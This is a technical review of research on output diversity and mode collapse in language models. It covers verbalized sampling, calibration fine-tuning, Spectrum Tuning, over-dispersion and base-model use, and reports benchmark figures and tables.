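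The tests of verbalized sampling covered poems, stories and jokes, with 30 outputs for each of 100 prompts per task. The method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning as direct requests for a single output did. One prompt was to continue a story from the words "Without a goodbye". Three direct requests produced three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

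Human raters also judged pairs of outputs, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar:

| Task | Single requests | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly all the gain for jokes came from asking for a list. For poems and stories, most of the gain came from also asking for the probabilities. Each row covers only one model and ten topics.

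The basic method reduced quality for some models, so the paper's statement that quality doesn't suffer is too strong. The average score from the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell from 68.6 to 63.7 for GPT-4.1's poems and from 48.7 to 41.5 for Llama 3.1 70B's, but rose from 60.6 to 69.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own poems. A version that asks for further batches in the same conversation avoided the loss for GPT-4.1, which scored 69.6 for quality while its diversity rose from 10.6% to 16.2%. Larger models generally gained more diversity and lost less quality.

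Other checks found little loss of accuracy or safety. With verbalized sampling, the models' top answers to 300 factual questions were right 33% of the time, compared with 31% for direct requests. They refused 97.5% of harmful requests, compared with 98.2% when asked directly. The extra variety was also useful for training. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 mathematics problems and fine-tuned smaller models on them. The smaller models' average test accuracy was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% with problems from direct requests, but rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling.

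One test of verbalized sampling measured the diversity of poems written by Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints. The base model's diversity was 45.4%. After DPO, it was 10.8% with direct requests and about 30% with verbalized sampling, or two thirds of the base level. This suggests that much of the variety was still in the model after DPO. But a model that writes five poems in a row can make each one different from the last, so the recovered variety isn't necessarily the same variety that the base model had.

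### What the stated probabilities mean

For the request "Name a US state", Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities that models wrote beside a list of all the states with how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text. The KL divergence was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet, compared with 0.44 for a plain list, which gives every state the same weight. The written probabilities therefore contain some information about how common each answer is.

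The numbers don't have to be good estimates of anything else. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) points out that this test compares them with how often an answer occurs, not with the chance that an event happens, so a model could pass it and still make poor forecasts. The numbers are even harder to interpret for jokes, because there are so many possible jokes that five of them should have a tiny combined probability unless the model has collapsed. The paper also cites earlier work in which models' confidences in several candidate answers often added up to more than 1.

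Zhang and colleagues kept every answer and ignored the probabilities in their creative writing tests, but they used the probabilities in a simulation where models played people being persuaded to donate part of a $2 payment to charity. They compared the simulated donations with real ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It was 0.390 for direct requests and 0.287 for plain lists. Drawing from five candidates in proportion to their stated probabilities lowered it to 0.246. Letting the model decide how many candidates to list, then picking one with equal chances, lowered it to 0.198. These two versions differ in more than the weighting, but the result gives no sign that the weights help. The average error for individual donations barely changed, from 0.649 for direct requests to 0.625 for the equal-chance version, so the models matched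 the spread of donations more closely without getting much better at predicting how much each person would give.

Asking for probabilities can still change what a model lists. Jhang had models give five estimates of how likely a statement was, each with a weight. In two OpenAI models, leaving out the weights roughly halved the spread of the estimates. Across 15 model set-ups, weighted lists reduced the share of answers at the extremes by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points compared with single estimates, but they also made the estimates move less in response to new evidence, by up to 13.7 points.

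The probabilities seem to add little when the possible answers are easy to list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared prompts on simple questions with many right answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid answers when asked only for a list and 87% when also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92% and 94%.

Written distributions also work best for the kind of model most people use. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tested models on nine tasks involving human behaviour, and written distributions tended to be more accurate than sampled ones, as they were for GPT-4o on opinion polls. But Centaur, the Llama model trained on human choices, ranked second when researchers sampled its answers and last when it wrote out the distribution. Training on people's choices seems to have improved its sampled answers but not the distributions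 it writes.

### Lists and independent draws

When a model writes a list in one call, each item can depend on the ones before it, so the items are not independent draws. Zhang and colleagues had models simulate 600 rolls of a die, five per call. The KL divergence from a fair die was 0.926 for direct requests, 0.058 for plain lists and 0.027 for verbalized sampling. This measure depends only on how often each number appears in total. A model that wrote five different numbers in every list could therefore have a divergence of zero, although five rolls of a fair die are all different only 9% of the time.

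This doesn't matter to someone who wants five story ideas, and avoiding repeats may even help, but it matters in a simulation, where two respondents should be able to give the same answer. One solution is to make a separate call for each respondent and pick one answer at random from the list it returns. The calls share no context, so the draws are independent. But the model has to write five answers for every one used, and an answer that never appears on a list can never be drawn.

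### Training on random numbers

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained models to sample properly from a single request, rather than changing the prompt. They call the method calibration fine-tuning, which differs from calibration-aware fine-tuning, the method that corrected confidence in multiple-choice answers. Each training prompt asks for one random number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean and width.

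The method has two versions. With soft targets, the model learns the right probability for every next token. Suppose the answer should be 12 with probability 20%, 15 with probability 30% and 30 with probability 50%, and each digit is a token. The first digit should then be 1 or 3 with equal probability. After a 1, the next digit should be 2 with probability 40% and 5 with probability 60%. Training minimises the KL divergence from these targets to the model's probabilities. With hard targets, a program draws numbers from the distribution and the model trains on them with ordinary log loss. Each example then shows only one outcome, so this version used about ten times as many training steps. When the researchers gave both versions the same number of steps, they found no statistically significant difference.

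The researchers fine-tuned 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on 24 types of distribution and tested them on 12 others. The paper calls the starting models "base", but all of them had already been post-trained. Fine-tuning typically cut error on the new distributions to between a quarter and a half of its original size. No single temperature let the starting models both give valid answers and fit the distributions as well as the fine-tuned models did. String Seed of Thought, a prompting method in which the model writes a random string and uses it to choose an answer, helped when models followed the procedure but did worse than fine-tuning overall.

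The training also changed answers to requests that didn't involve numbers. Baldelli and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 102 requests for things like a random city, animal or food. The table also gives scores on NoveltyBench, which rewards answers that are both different and useful, and on a combined test of general abilities.

| Model | Different answers, start / soft / hard | NoveltyBench, start / soft / hard | General abilities, start / soft / hard |
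|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 11% / 49% / 36% | 3.39 / 4.10 / 3.85 | 0.68 / 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6% / 40% / 30% | 2.27 / 2.86 / 2.62 | 0.72 / 0.68 / 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36% / 19% / 18% | 3.39 / 3.13 / 3.18 | 0.48 / 0.46 / 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 36% / 73% / 77% | 3.79 / 2.18 / 2.62 | 0.46 / 0.33 / 0.39 |

Both versions raised the share of different answers in eight of the 12 models. The training data contained only numbers, so the models must have already known the extra cities and animals. This complicates the division between hidden and lost variety, because the variety was hidden but single requests brought it out only after the weights changed. The test doesn't show whether each city came up as often as it should, because a request for a random city doesn't specify a distribution.

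The drawbacks varied from model to model. GPT-OSS gave more varied answers, but they were less useful, and its general abilities declined. Scores fell most consistently on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have made the models reason less. With soft targets, 11 of the 12 models predicted ordinary text as well as before or better, so the method didn't simply flatten every prediction.

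### Training on varied human answers

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) started from true base models and used a much wider range of data, collecting more than 90 tasks in which many answers are acceptable, including opinion surveys, individual people's judgements, poems and random draws. Each training example describes a task and then gives several outputs in random order, and the loss covers only the outputs. The model has only the description when it predicts the first output, so it minimizes its loss by spreading probability over everything that fits. Each later output gives it more evidence about the particular person or distribution, and it learns to adjust its predictions.

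They trained three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. To test variety, they sampled 100 answers for each of 22 tasks with checkable answers and counted the distinct valid ones. The table gives the average counts and the models' average Jensen–Shannon divergence from target distributions on seven other datasets, most of them about human responses. Lower divergence means a closer match to the target.

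| Model | Task description only | Three examples only | Description and examples | Divergence from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 | 0.083 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 | 0.228 |
| Spectrum Tuning from base | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 0.069 |
| Spectrum Tuning from instruction-tuned | 33.4 | 42.0 | 45.2 | 0.069 |

The largest gain came when the model was given only a description. Across individual models and datasets, Spectrum Tuning matched the target distributions better than the base models did in ten cases, showed no clear difference in ten, and did worse in one.

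The last row is evidence that a fairly modest amount of further training can undo the narrowing caused by instruction tuning. After the same training, instruction-tuned models produced nearly as much variety as base models and matched the targets equally well. The test tasks came from different sources than the training tasks, so the models can't have just memorised the answers.

But the resulting models are not general assistants. They performed about as well as base models on standard ability tests, and generally worse than instruction-tuned ones. They also often failed to meet precise requirements such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best answer and covering the whole range of answers might conflict so deeply that each needs its own model.

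Some newer methods try to give a single model a control for how varied its output is. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with special tokens that stand for different modes of answering. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to produce different correct answers on demand, and reports that this kept the model's attempts at mathematics and coding problems varied during later reinforcement learning.

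### Models that vary too much

Spectrum Tuning and the hard-target method are both forms of supervised fine-tuning, the stage that removed most of the diversity from Olmo 3's Think model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* argues that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently narrow a model's output. It measures variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divides the model's collision probability by the human one. If people split 70/30 between two answers, two of them agree 58% of the time. If a model splits 99/1, two of its answers match 98% of the time, so its ratio is 1.69. A model that splits 50/50 has a ratio of 0.86, which means it varies too much.

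The study proves that the gap between the model's and people's collision probabilities is at most the square root of KL(people‖model). Log loss is lowest when that divergence is zero, so a model that fits human answers well enough must also vary its answers about as much as people do.

Four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters were then trained on answers from three large social surveys. Three of them started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5 2B, started close to 1. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey. But training on a small dataset could make the ratio worse. Qwen3.5 2B's ratio rose to 2.22 early in training on one survey before falling again.

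On programming problems, the starting models had ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. The two Qwen models' programs varied more in structure than human programs, the two Gemma models' programs varied less, and training on human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have been mistakes, because the human programs had all passed the tests while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

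These results suggest that fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's output. The effect depends on the variety and number of training answers. A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee fidelity, though, since a model can have the right amount of variety and still favour the wrong answer.

### Similarities that standard measures miss

Researchers usually judge methods that aim to preserve variety, such as MARA, by comparing the wording or sentence vectors of outputs. These measures may count ten stories with different characters and settings as varied, even if all ten open with the weather and move from grief to hope. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, found that openings and emotional arcs still narrowed under these methods.

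The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies unstated preferences in the reward. If a reward slightly favours hopeful endings, a model can meet a demand for variety by changing the plot while keeping the ending that scores best. The same might happen with verbalized sampling. The three varied continuations of "Without a goodbye" were all about a sudden loss, although that opening already suggests one.

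### Using the base model

Anyone with access to a base model can avoid the narrowing, but has to work harder to get usable answers. In Sorensen and colleagues' tests, fewer than 20% of the base models' outputs were valid when the prompt only described the task, compared with more than 70% for instruction-tuned models. The first table from that study shows that adding three examples to the prompt raised the base models' number of different valid answers from about 6 to 44 per 100 attempts, more than twice what instruction-tuned models produced with the same prompt. A base model with a few examples may therefore be enough for tasks with a reliable checker.

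Open-ended requests are harder. In a test with human annotators, a base version of Gemma 3 12B that saw four sample conversations gave valid replies a little over 40% of the time. A post-trained model could filter out the bad replies, but if it keeps only the ones it rates highest, it will reintroduce the preferences that narrowed the answers. A safer method would be to have it reject invalid replies and choose at random among the rest.

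Base models also lack the training that teaches assistants to refuse harmful requests, so a public service built on one needs separate safeguards. Spectrum Tuning doesn't provide this training either, because it focuses on matching distributions rather than chat. Sorensen and colleagues note that many companies restrict access to their base models, and ask whether companies could offer models that match distributions well while keeping their safety constraints. For now, users of most leading commercial models can't choose the base version, so they must rely on prompting and whatever fine-tuning the company allows.
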